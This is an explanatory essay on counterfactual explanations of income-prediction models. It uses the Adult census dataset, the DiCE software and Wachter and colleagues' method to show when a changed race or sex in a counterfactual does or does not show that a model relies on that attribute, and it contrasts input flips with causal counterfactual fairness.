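# Changing Race, Sex or Marital Status in Counterfactual Explanations of Income Models

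## What is a counterfactual explanation of an income prediction?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a person's data for which a model gives a different result, offered as an explanation of the first result. For instance, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Software can produce such explanations for almost any machine-learning model, and researchers often test it on models that predict income from survey data. In these tests, the software may change a person's race, sex or marital status. Some researchers value the resulting explanations as evidence of discrimination. Others think they are useless as advice, misleading about the model, or based on a confused supposition about the person.

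*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) gives an example using a model that predicts from eight facts about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. One case is a single white woman of 22 who finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a private-sector service job. The model predicts that she earns $50,000 or less. The paper's software, DiCE (short for diverse counterfactual explanations), returned four altered versions of her, and the model predicts that all four earn more than $50,000. A dash marks an unchanged value.

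| | Hours | Education | Occupation | Employer | Race | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | High school | Service | Private | White | 22 | Single | Female |
| First | – | Master's | – | – | – | 65 | Married | Male |
| Second | – | Doctorate | – | Self-employed | – | 34 | – | – |
| Third | 33 | – | White-collar | – | – | 47 | Married | – |
| Fourth | 57 | Professional school | – | – | – | – | Married | – |

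The first version means that the model would have predicted an income of more than $50,000 if she had been a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The other three versions don't change her sex or race, but two of them change her marital status to married.

Sex, race and marital status are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts their use in decisions. Which attributes are protected depends on the law and the setting. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that studies using this dataset mostly treat sex, race and age as protected, though they also cite one that adds marital status and country of origin.

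### The Adult dataset

The 22-year-old woman comes from a dataset called Adult, or Census Income. Barry Becker extracted it from US government data, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated it to a public archive of test datasets in 1996. The archive's page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 records with 14 features each, including age, education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains, country of origin, race, sex and marital status. Each record also has a label showing whether the person's income was above $50,000. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had more than $100 of income. Le Quy and colleagues found that two thirds of the records describe men and about a quarter have the high-income label. After they removed incomplete records, 86% of the remaining people were white.

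Another column gives the person's "relationship", with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". It is a classic example of a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. A model that receives "Husband" has effectively received "male", even without the sex column. Mothilal and colleagues' eight-feature version leaves out the relationship column but keeps sex, race and marital status. DiCE's documentation shows that the simplified version also reduces Adult's five values for race to two, white and other.

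The archive describes the source only as the "1994 Census database", which is ambiguous. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to the annual supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. They matched Adult's columns against more than 400 candidate variables and rebuilt a slightly larger version of the file, with actual incomes instead of the yes-or-no label.

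Adult seems to have become a standard test partly by accident. The earliest fairness paper found to use it dates from 2009, and its authors chose Adult partly because it included sensitive attributes. A much-cited 2013 paper used it again, later authors used it to compare their methods with that paper's, and the main fairness toolkits then included it as a ready-made example. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had counted more than 300 fairness papers that relied on it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, found Adult in 118 of them. The next most common dataset, a set of criminal-justice records, appeared in 81.

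The Adult dataset's worst fault is probably its $50,000 threshold. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Only about one woman in nine earned more than that, so a model can score well on women by predicting "low" nearly every time. A logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained was right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, against 85% overall. When they varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000, the measured unfairness of models changed substantially, and so did the accuracy lost by removing it. The people to whom the counterfactual question "what would have raised your prediction?" applies are disproportionately women and Black people, partly because of where the threshold was set in the 1990s.

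*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* also lists smaller problems. About 7% of records have missing values, respondents in household surveys tend to under-report income, the file caps capital gains at $99,999, and one of the race categories is outdated. The paper calls the prediction task contrived, which seems right.

Ding and colleagues built a replacement, ACSIncome, from a much larger and more recent government survey. The 2018 edition has about 1.66 million records and ten features. It keeps the $50,000 threshold by default so that researchers can swap it in for Adult, but their software lets users choose another. They acknowledge that it covers only the United States. The newer data did not remove the disparities. A model trained on the rebuilt 1994 data correctly identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people. On the 2018 data the gap was wider, at 14.8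 percentage points.

The Adult dataset is still widely used. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 of 95 studies, more than any other dataset, and two of the six test tasks in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) come from it. Some papers now use both Adult and the newer ACSIncome. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) labels them "Old Adult" and "New Adult" and keeps the old one despite its problems because researchers expect to see it. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also uses both, with the ACSIncome income threshold lowered to the median of about $38,000. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the newer survey in its main evaluation and Adult as an extra check.

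### A prediction, not a decision

Nobody gains or loses anything when the model predicts that the 22-year-old woman's income is below $50,000, and the survey had already recorded the true answer. Researchers use the task as a stand-in for decisions such as lending and hiring, and they tend to describe it in the vocabulary of those decisions. Mothilal and colleagues begin their paper with a rejected loan applicant, and define the person in need of an explanation as someone who received "an unfavorable decision". Le Quy and colleagues classify the Adult dataset as finance data. The substitution is reasonable for testing whether an algorithm works, but less sound for arguing about what someone deserves to be told, because nobody applies for a high income prediction as they would for a loan.

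The counterfactuals in the table show what the model would have output, not what the woman would have earned. Confusing the two is a second mistake, and an easier one to make. Mothilal and colleagues write of "getting married for a higher income", although in the next sentence they attribute the marriages to correlation, since married people in the data earn more. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) states that such explanations identify what causes the system's output and need not reveal anything about causes in the world. Two examples from the manual for the DiCE software illustrate this. In *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, one search method returns four versions of an unmarried man of 27, and all four are married. On another page, the model predicts the higher income for a version of a married woman of 29 who is single and has a government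 job. The two examples contradict each other as advice about marriage, but both can be true as descriptions of two trained models.

### How the software finds a counterfactual

The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted a way to explain automated decisions under European data-protection law without disclosing or simplifying the model's inner workings. Their explanations list the variable values that led the model to return its score, and other values for those variables that would have led to a different score if "all other variables had remained constant". Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

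Finding them is training run backwards. To train a model, one holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. Wachter and colleagues search for the altered person x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the list of the person's actual values, x′ is the altered list, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered list, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′. The second term, d(x, x′), measures the distance between the altered list and the actual one. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. One solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall,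 one runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

Everything then hangs on d. Their suggestion is

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

where j runs over the features, xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the old and new values of feature j, and MADⱼ is that feature's median absolute deviation. To get it, take the median of the feature across the dataset, work out how far each person lies from that median, and take the median of those gaps. For five people aged 22, 30, 37, 45 and 60 the median age is 37, the gaps are 15, 7, 0, 8 and 23, and the MAD is 8. A change of 12 years then costs 12/8, or 1.5. The division makes years comparable with hours or dollars, and it makes features that vary a lot between people cheap to change. Adding up absolute differences, where one might have squared them, tends to produce answers that alter a few features and leave the rest alone.

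Their small experiment shows how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With squared distance and no rescaling, the counterfactual had a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white.

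The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, which correspond to nobody. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, then keeping the closer result. The MAD formula also fails on two-valued features when more than half the people share a value, because the median gap is then zero and the formula divides by it. This happens in Adult with sex, and with race once it has only two values, so categories need a different rule.

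### Several counterfactuals at once, and the price of a category

DiCE supplies such a rule, and it also asks for several counterfactuals together, on the thought that a person who cannot use one may be able to use another. For a person x it looks for k altered versions c₁ to cₖ that minimise

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first term is the average penalty for versions that miss the wanted class y. Wachter and colleagues' squared error stays above zero until the output equals the target exactly. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the output is well past the decision threshold (at a probability of about 0.73 for a model with a standard logistic output), so it doesn't push the search to make further changes. The second term is the average distance between the versions and the real person.

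The third term rewards variety. K is a square table whose entry for versions i and j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. For two versions at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², so two identical versions score 0 and two versions at distance 1 score 0.75. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between closeness and variety. Mothilal and colleagues chose 0.5 and 1, which are still the defaults in DiCE's source code.

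For the numerical features (age and weekly hours), the distance is the average MAD-weighted change. The distance for categorical features is cruder. Each feature scores 1 if its value differs and 0 if it does not, and the scores are averaged over the income model's six categorical features: education, occupation, type of employer, race, marital status and sex. Each change therefore adds one sixth to the distance. Changing a person's race adds as much as changing her occupation, and going from high school to a doctorate adds no more than going from high school to a year or two of college.

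Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the penalty for a change on how common each value is, but rejected this because rarity does not measure how hard something is to change. The fixed penalty doesn't measure this either, but they treat it as a default that users can override. DiCE lets users give higher weights to features that are harder to change, or forbid changes to a feature altogether.

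DiCE's search can turn "female" into "male" as easily as it adds an hour of work, because it treats both as changes to numbers. It gives every category value its own column holding a number between 0 and 1, with a penalty that pushes the columns for one feature to add up to 1. The search adjusts these numbers, along with age and hours, to lower the total loss. At the end, DiCE picks the value with the largest number for each categorical feature.

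### Valid, minimal, irreducible

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's result. All four versions of the woman of 22 are valid. A counterfactual is minimal if no other valid one is closer to the original by the chosen distance. The married man of 65 is not minimal, because he differs from the woman of 22 in three categories and 43 years of age, while the self-employed woman of 34 with a doctorate differs in two categories and 12 years. He can still be included because the variety term favors versions that are unlike the others, even when they are farther from the original.

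A valid counterfactual is irreducible if undoing any of its changes, alone or together, loses the new result. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* includes this condition in its definition of an explanation, to exclude features that aren't needed for the new result. Checking it for the man of 65, who has four changes, would require running the model on the fourteen versions that keep some of the changes and undo the rest. DiCE makes one pass that moves numerical features back towards their original values where this preserves the new result, but the pass leaves categorical features unchanged. So the high prediction for the married man of 65 may depend on his being male, or the master's degree and the extra 43 years may have been enough.

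A counterfactual can also be irreducible without being minimal. In an example from the DiCE manual, the model predicts that a self-employed married man of 31, who works in sales and whose race is listed as "other", earns more than $50,000. Changing only his race, to white, moves the prediction to the lower income class. That counterfactual is irreducible, since undoing its only change gives back the original man. But making him 32 also moves the prediction to the lower class, and by DiCE's distance a year of age is a smaller change than a change of race as long as the MAD of age exceeds three years, as it surely does in a dataset of people aged 17 to 90.

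### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactual explanations could help a person understand why a decision was made, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what to change to get a better result in future. The third purpose is now called recourse, meaning changes a person could make to get a better result from the model.

Suppose the income model were deciding on a loan. The first version of the 22-year-old woman would be nearly useless as recourse, because she cannot choose to become 65 and a lender that advised her to be male would risk a lawsuit. The fourth version includes a professional degree and longer hours, but it also requires her to be married. For contesting the decision, "male" is the most interesting word in the table, although what it proves is still an open question. How well the versions help her understand the decision depends on what she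 wants to know. All four lie on the other side of the model's dividing line, so they give her some idea of where the line runs, but they do not show which of the changes carried her over it.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this, writing that the closest counterfactual is not always the most helpful and that relevance depends partly on whether the person can change the variables in question. Mothilal and colleagues encountered the same problem in another of their examples, a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For one African-American woman, changing her race to Caucasian was enough to change the prediction. They concede that she cannot act on this information, but they would still show it to her because it accurately describes how the model treats her case and raises the question of racial bias.

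## Does a changed race or sex show that the model relies on it?

A changed race or sex shows that the model relies on it if the counterfactual is minimal. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged, however, does not show that the model ignores race. Wachter and colleagues made both points in 2017, and limited the first to the kinds of distance they used. Much of the software people use, including DiCE, returns counterfactuals that are not minimal, so a changed race in its output may not show that the model relies on race.

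### Why a changed race counts as evidence

Let x be the person and x′ the nearest altered version that gets the new result, and suppose x′ has a different race. Take x′, put the original race back, and leave the other changes in place. Call the outcome x″. If race made no difference to the model here, then f(x″) = f(x′), and x″ would get the new result too. But x″ has one change fewer. When the distance adds up a positive cost for each changed feature, as Wachter and colleagues' distances do,

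d(x, x″) = d(x, x′) − (cost of changing race) < d(x, x′)

That makes x″ a nearer valid version than x′, which contradicts the choice of x′ as the nearest. So f(x″) and f(x′) must differ, and race affects the model's output once the other changes are made.

The argument applies to any feature or group of changes, not just race, so under such a distance every minimal counterfactual is also irreducible.

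If the nearest accepted counterfactual changes an applicant's race, this proves that race matters for the altered person x′, who may be quite unlike the applicant. Suppose a lending rule gives 2 points for a degree and 2 points for being white, with a pass mark of 4. A Black applicant without a degree has no points, and the nearest accepted version of him is white and has a degree. The rule uses race, but changing only his race would leave him with 2 points, and he would still be rejected. Race does matter for x′, who has a degree and would be rejected if he were Black. Wachter and colleagues write that in such cases the treatment "of that individual" depends on race, which is a little too strong.

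When race is the only change, the counterfactual shows directly that the model relies on race. Then x″ is x, and the counterfactual is an input flip, which changes the protected attribute's value and leaves every other value as it was. No proof is necessary, and the counterfactual needn't be minimal. Mothilal and colleagues' reoffending example provides this direct evidence, because the defendant's prediction changed when only her race became Caucasian. Their income example of a married man of 65 does not, because his sex changed along with three other values.

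### Why an unchanged race proves nothing

Now lower the pass mark in the lending rule to 2, so that it accepts an applicant when

2·degree + 2·white ≥ 2

where "degree" and "white" are each 1 or 0. There are only four kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Points | Result | Nearest change that reverses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no degree | 0 | Rejected | Degree alone, or race alone |
| Black, degree | 2 | Accepted | Degree |
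| White, no degree | 2 | Accepted | Race |
| White, degree | 4 | Accepted | Degree and race together |

The rejected applicant has two counterfactuals, changing race to white and getting a degree, and they are equally near if a change in any category adds the same distance. Software that returns only one may well return "get a degree". If someone has made a change of race add more distance because people can't change their race, getting a degree becomes the single nearest counterfactual. The advice is then correct and useful, but it hides that no white applicant needs a degree.

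The Black applicant with a degree is a harder case. His nearest counterfactual leaves his race unchanged, and flipping only his race doesn't change the result, because as a white man he would have 4 points and still pass. One therefore has to look at other people to see that the rule uses race.

The general reason, according to Wachter and colleagues, is that counterfactuals describe "only some of the dependencies" between a decision and the facts about a person. They also doubt that explaining single decisions is the right way to find systematic bias, and expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better.

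### The five law students

Their own example is the law-school experiment described earlier. The model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and 941 weights in total. They chose the dataset knowing that models trained on it tend to be biased against Black students, so they expected race to appear in the counterfactuals. A prediction of 0 is average. These are the results for five students with the MAD-weighted distance.

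| Student | Race | Grade average | Exam score | Prediction | Changes that give an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | Exam score 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | Exam score 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | Exam score 33.5, race white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | Exam score 35.8, race white |
| 5 | White | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | Exam score 34.9 |

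Wachter and colleagues write these counterfactuals as sentences, and only the two Black students' sentences include "and you were 'white'". The fifth student, who is white, also has a below-average prediction, but his sentence mentions only the exam. His explanation alone would give a reader no reason to suspect that the network uses race.

The published figures are enough to estimate how much race affects this network's predictions. The first student's prediction falls by 0.17 when the exam score drops by 5 points, or about 0.034 per point, and the other two white students give nearly the same rate. The third student's counterfactual is white, has an exam score of 33.5 and gets a prediction of 0. Removing the extra 5.5 points should lower that to about −0.19. So changing this student's race alone would have raised the prediction from −0.77 to roughly −0.19, a gain of 0.58. The same calculation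 for the fourth student gives 0.58 too. Being white therefore raises the prediction by about as much as 17 extra exam points.

Plain squared distance favored changes to the grade average because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them adds less to the distance. It gave the fifth student an average of 8.4 and the second an average of −1.6. When Wachter and colleagues rescaled each feature by its spread, the grade averages returned to plausible values and most of the change was in the exam scores. Both Black students became white under all three distances. That is reassuring about these two students, but it isn't guaranteed. If changing race had added enough to the distance, the counterfactuals would have kept them Black and given them very high exam scores, assuming such scores could make up the difference. Whoever chooses the distance therefore has some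 control over whether race appears among the changes.

Before Wachter and colleagues forced race to be 0 (white) or 1 (Black), their search with plain squared distance changed it for all five students. The three white students got values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, which showed that the network's predictions for white students also depend on race, but forcing race to be 0 or 1 removed that evidence.

In one case the correction may have removed a change of race that it should have kept. The second student's original counterfactual had a race of 0.9 and almost unchanged grades, at a squared distance of 0.86. The corrected one keeps the student white and has a grade average of −1.6, at a squared distance of about 32. Setting race to 1 and adjusting the grades slightly should have given a squared distance of little more than 1. The published answer therefore doesn't look like the nearest one, which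 would probably have made this white student Black. The procedure should have kept the closer of the results for the two races, so either the search with race at 1 got stuck or something went wrong in the comparison. The lending rule is still enough to show that an unchanged race proves nothing about whether a model relies on race, but this example suggests that a search can't be relied on to find the minimum, even with three features.

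### Changes that do nothing

A poor search can also make the opposite error and keep a change of race that has no effect. Three features of DiCE make this likely.

The search starts each counterfactual from random values and adjusts them for at most 5,000 steps, so a counterfactual may begin with a different race or sex from the original person's. If the model ignores that attribute, changing it doesn't affect the prediction, and only the distance term pulls it back towards the original value.

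The reward for variety pushes the other way. Suppose DiCE is looking for two counterfactuals for a model that ignores race, and that a change of occupation is enough to get the new result. Two versions that both change only occupation to the same value are identical, so the determinant in DiCE's objective is 0. Now change the race in one of them. Its distance from the original person grows by one sixth, which, with the paper's weights, adds

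(0.5 / 2) · (1/6) ≈ 0.04

to the loss. The two versions are now one sixth apart, so the determinant rises to

1 − (6/7)² ≈ 0.27

and the loss falls by that much. The useless change of race pays for itself more than six times over. Any other harmless change would do as well, and race has no special attraction for the software beyond being as cheap as every other category. But it means that even a perfect search could return a needless change of race, because the thing it minimises is no longer distance alone.

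The clean-up pass in the 2020 version of DiCE would be the natural place to catch the problem, but it restores only numerical features. DiCE's current source code has the same limitation and also skips any numerical change larger than a small threshold, which is at most the feature's MAD and by default usually less. It therefore leaves in place a change in age from 22 to 65 or a change in sex from female to male.

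DiCE's manual contains clear examples of changes to race and sex that weren't needed to change the model's prediction, although it doesn't point them out. The model predicts a high income for the 31-year-old man whose race the data lists as "other". One counterfactual makes him a white woman with an associate degree, and the model then predicts a low income. Elsewhere in the manual, the same model also predicts a low income when he has the associate degree and is white but still male, and when the degree is the only change.

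Another counterfactual in the manual changes his education to high-school graduate, his occupation to "other/unknown" and his race to white. A separate search found that the changes to education and occupation are enough to produce a low income prediction. The model does use race in his case, as the earlier example of changing his race alone showed, but a reader could not have learned this from the counterfactual with all three changes, because its change of race was unnecessary.

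DiCE can use these changes to score each feature's importance. The score is the share of counterfactuals in which the feature changed, whether or not the change was necessary. In the manual's first run of this kind, three of the four counterfactuals change the man's race, which would give race an importance of 0.75. In at least two of those three, the model would give the new result without the change in race. The code requires at least ten counterfactuals per person to calculate the score. A larger sample makes the score steadier, but it still counts unnecessary changes.

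Zhu and You (2026), in *xai-cola*, call the output of most counterfactual software "often highly redundant", and offer a tool that removes changes not needed for the new result. In tests on a credit dataset and a criminal-justice dataset, with two types of model, it removed between 8% and 25% of the changes in DiCE's counterfactuals, and 10% to 14% in those from Wachter and colleagues' method. The largest reduction for any method was 45%. These figures don't cover Adult or separate race and sex from other features, but they suggest that a reader who takes every listed change as a reason for the result will often be wrong.

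Mothilal and colleagues write that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they give its direct output. This is right about the altered person as a whole, but the output doesn't show that each listed difference affected the prediction.

### Restoring the attribute

One can test this by restoring the protected attribute's original value, keeping the other changes, and running the model again. If the result reverts, the model's output depends on the attribute for a person with those other changes. If the new result remains, changing the attribute was unnecessary and should be removed from the explanation.

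For the married man of 65, one would run the model on a married woman of 65 with a master's degree. Marital status may be protected too, so one would also run it on a single man and a single woman with the same age and degree. Each of the three runs takes a fraction of a second. The last run restores both attributes because being male or being married might be enough on its own to keep the prediction high. The prediction could then stay high when one restores either attribute alone and change only when one restores both.

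Changing the counterfactual man back to a woman tests whether sex matters for a 65-year-old with a master's degree. An input flip on the original woman, which changes only her sex, is worth adding because it tests whether sex matters for a single 22-year-old in a service job. The two results can differ, as the lending rule with a pass mark of 4 shows, and a person who wants to contest a decision will usually care more about the second.

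Neither test can show that a model doesn't use race. The counterfactual for the man of 31 changed his race needlessly, yet his prediction did depend on race. The Black applicant with a degree would have passed under either race, although the rule gave points for being white. To support the conclusion that a model doesn't use race, one would have to run the flip on everyone in the data, and ideally on combinations of features that the data lacks. Even if the model passed, that would show only that it doesn't use the race column directly, since other features can carry the same information.

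The restoring test takes little computation, but it isn't a standard part of the software. Users have to run it themselves, which someone who receives only the explanation can't do.

### Language models that explain the income model

Most people find a table of changed values awkward to read, so explanations often go through another step first. Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation*, use language models to turn the table into prose. They trained a decision tree on Adult, generated counterfactuals for it with DiCE, and gave each person's original and altered records to a small language model, which wrote three draft explanations. A somewhat larger model compared and merged the drafts. Both models had learned the task from the output of a much larger one.

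In the worked example, the tree predicts a low income for a divorced white man of 33 in a blue-collar job. It predicts a high income in the counterfactual, where he is married, has a white-collar job and belongs to the race category "other". According to one draft, race may affect "the model's perception of economic status". According to another, the change of race might reflect broader economic disparities, with a less direct effect. A third gave greater age as part of the reason, although his age hadn't changed.

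The merging model detected the mistake about age. For race, it generated speculation that "other" might include groups with higher average incomes, then that the change might have a slight positive effect, and finally that its role was secondary or unclear without more data.

The tree itself was also available to check. It has a depth of four, so it applies at most four yes-or-no tests before predicting someone's income, and contains at most 15 tests altogether. One could print it and see whether race appears, or restore the man's race to white and run the tree again. It seems quite likely that changing his race did nothing, given how DiCE works and how much better marital status and occupation predict income, but running the tree again would settle it. The language models had only the two versions of the man and a description of the dataset, so they could only guess whether the change mattered.

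Giorgi and colleagues evaluated the explanations in two ways, one of which was automatic scoring. The automatic scores measure whether a structured list that accompanies the prose gives the correct old and new values for each feature and the correct two predictions. For the pair of models they chose, 98% of explanations on Adult had a perfect list of features. If a counterfactual changes race needlessly, the list must still include that change to be scored as correct.

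Giorgi and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on language, clarity and coherence. The combined system's average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.6. The lowest was for how clearly the text described the changes "that led to the counterfactual outcome". The wording of that question assumes that the changes led to the outcome, which participants could not check. Neither the scores nor the survey tests whether race affected the tree's prediction. Giorgi and colleagues warn that such texts could be persuasive but subtly inaccurate and could mask bias in a model. The example suggests a second danger, that fluent text can give a social explanation for a change the search made at random.

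### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can also predict income itself and then generate a counterfactual intended to change that prediction. This removes the need for a separate search, but there is no assurance that the counterfactual is valid.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models on an income task with only two features, age and education. Combining 80 ages with 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible people, and each model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. From these predictions, the researchers could find the true nearest counterfactual for every person. They then asked each model for its own counterfactual and, in a new conversation, had the same model make a prediction for the altered person.

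When the models were simply asked for a counterfactual, an average of 97% of their answers on the income task were valid, but the changes were larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, always gave valid answers but overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 16% of the largest possible distance. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity fell to 36%, and they tended to make changes too small to affect their own predictions. With this instruction, they named a true nearest counterfactual for between 4% and 32% of people, depending on the model.

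This task doesn't include race or sex, and its only possible protected attribute is age. Its results still undermine the condition needed to infer that the model relies on a changed attribute. A change in a counterfactual that is far from minimal may be needless, and an invalid counterfactual doesn't even change the prediction. Another task, predicting heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, is more relevant because it includes sex. In 34% of its cases, o3 answered the plain request by moving to the highest or lowest point in the whole dataset. For many patients, that would presumably include a change of sex, whether or not sex had affected the prediction.

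Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the models' poor performance. The better models could compare distances almost perfectly, and o3 got all 1,000 test questions right. The predictions were also stable enough to explain. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. A better clue came from 30 reasoning traces that a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote on a house-price task. The model never tried to predict its own answer for the altered house, and it often wrote as if some other model would make the prediction. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

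Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, used fuller descriptions of people from 2018 census data, including their occupations, and found low validity even without a request for minimal changes. Their results also show that validity can look misleadingly high if the model still has access to the earlier conversation. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its altered people in a fresh conversation, 67% received the intended prediction. When the original prediction and the request for a counterfactual were still in the conversation, 99% did. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 53% and 99%. The earlier conversation contains the answer that the counterfactual is supposed to produce, so agreement there is weak evidence of how the model would judge such a person without it. A restoring test on a language model needs a fresh conversation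 for the same reason.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Language models have become far more capable since, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. It is unclear whether greater ability fixes the problem. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on the task, and they point out that common training methods don't reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

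## If a person's sex or race were different, what else would have to change?

Nothing else has to change if the question is how the model responds to an edited record. If the question is about the life a woman would have had as a man, everything her sex affected has to change too, perhaps including her working hours and occupation. The sentence "had she been a man, the model would have predicted a high income" can refer to either case, and it may be true in one and false in the other.

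An input flip changes only the protected attribute, so it describes an edited record. A causal counterfactual describes the person had that attribute been different, so it also changes everything that a causal model says would have differed as a result. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, call the first approach "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) and the second "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes made). Some of the confusion between them comes from shared vocabulary. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, point out that causal inference and explainable AI both rely on counterfactuals but use and interpret them differently.

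*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) includes the Adult record of a married, 37-year-old white man who works 55 hours a week in a protective-service job for a state government. His relationship is recorded as "Husband". Changing only his sex to "Female" produces a female "Husband", a combination that fits hardly anyone in a 1994 survey. Search software can produce such records too. In one of the paper's counterfactuals for a 33-year-old Black woman who has never married, she becomes white, married, 38 years old and a "Husband", while her sex remains "Female".

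If we change a man's sex to female but leave him listed as "Husband", the model will still return a prediction. That prediction shows how the model behaves, but it depends on how the model happens to extrapolate, because the training data contain few or no female husbands. Changing "Husband" to "Wife" makes the record consistent and requires only knowing what the words mean, but we need a theory of what sex affects to work out how many hours he would have worked as a woman.

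### Computing a causal counterfactual

The usual way to write down such a theory is a structural causal model, which consists of the observed features, the unrecorded background factors, and an equation for each feature that gives its value from its causes. One can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and the arrows must not form a loop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that

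hours = 38 + 4·male + U

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and U stands for everything else that affects a person's hours, such as health or ambition. An income model looks only at hours and predicts a high income at 41 or more. A woman works 39 hours, so the model predicts a low income. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

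1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person. Here 39 = 38 + 0 + U, so U = 1.
2. Set the attribute to its new value, so that male = 1.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the background factors unchanged. Her hours become 38 + 4 + 1 = 43.

At 43 hours the model predicts a high income. The input flip would have left her hours at 39 and her prediction low.

In this example, the flip changes more about her than her sex. She works more than most women, but a man who works 39 hours has U = −3, so he works less than most men. Kusner and colleagues make the general point that comparing two people who have the same recorded features but differ in the protected attribute means comparing people with different background factors.

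The two methods disagree for every woman who works at least 37 hours but fewer than 41, because she would have worked at least 41 as a man. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a measure of such cases called the positive switch rate, the proportion of people with an unfavorable prediction who would get a favorable one in the causal counterfactual. For women in this example, the rate is the share of those working under 41 hours who work at least 37, while the input flip would give a rate of zero.

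### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues built a definition of fairness on this computation. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the protected attribute A could take. Ŷ is the model's prediction, X stands for the other features, and the arrow in A←a′ means that one sets A to a′ and recomputes what follows from it. Both sides start from the same evidence, a person with features x and attribute a. The formula uses probabilities because the evidence doesn't always settle the background factors U. In the hours example it does, so the probability of a high prediction for the woman is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and the model fails.

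The definition applies to individuals because averages can hide discrimination. A model that treats half of a group much worse and the other half much better may show no average effect.

A counterfactually fair model can also fail the input flip. Suppose the income rule is changed to subtract 4 hours from every man's total before applying the threshold of 41. The rule now depends only on U, and nobody's prediction changes in the causal counterfactual. But if we edit only the sex of a woman who works 42 hours, the rule subtracts 4 hours that the edit never added, leaving 38, and her prediction falls from high to low. An auditor who relied on input flips would accept the original rule and reject the fair one.

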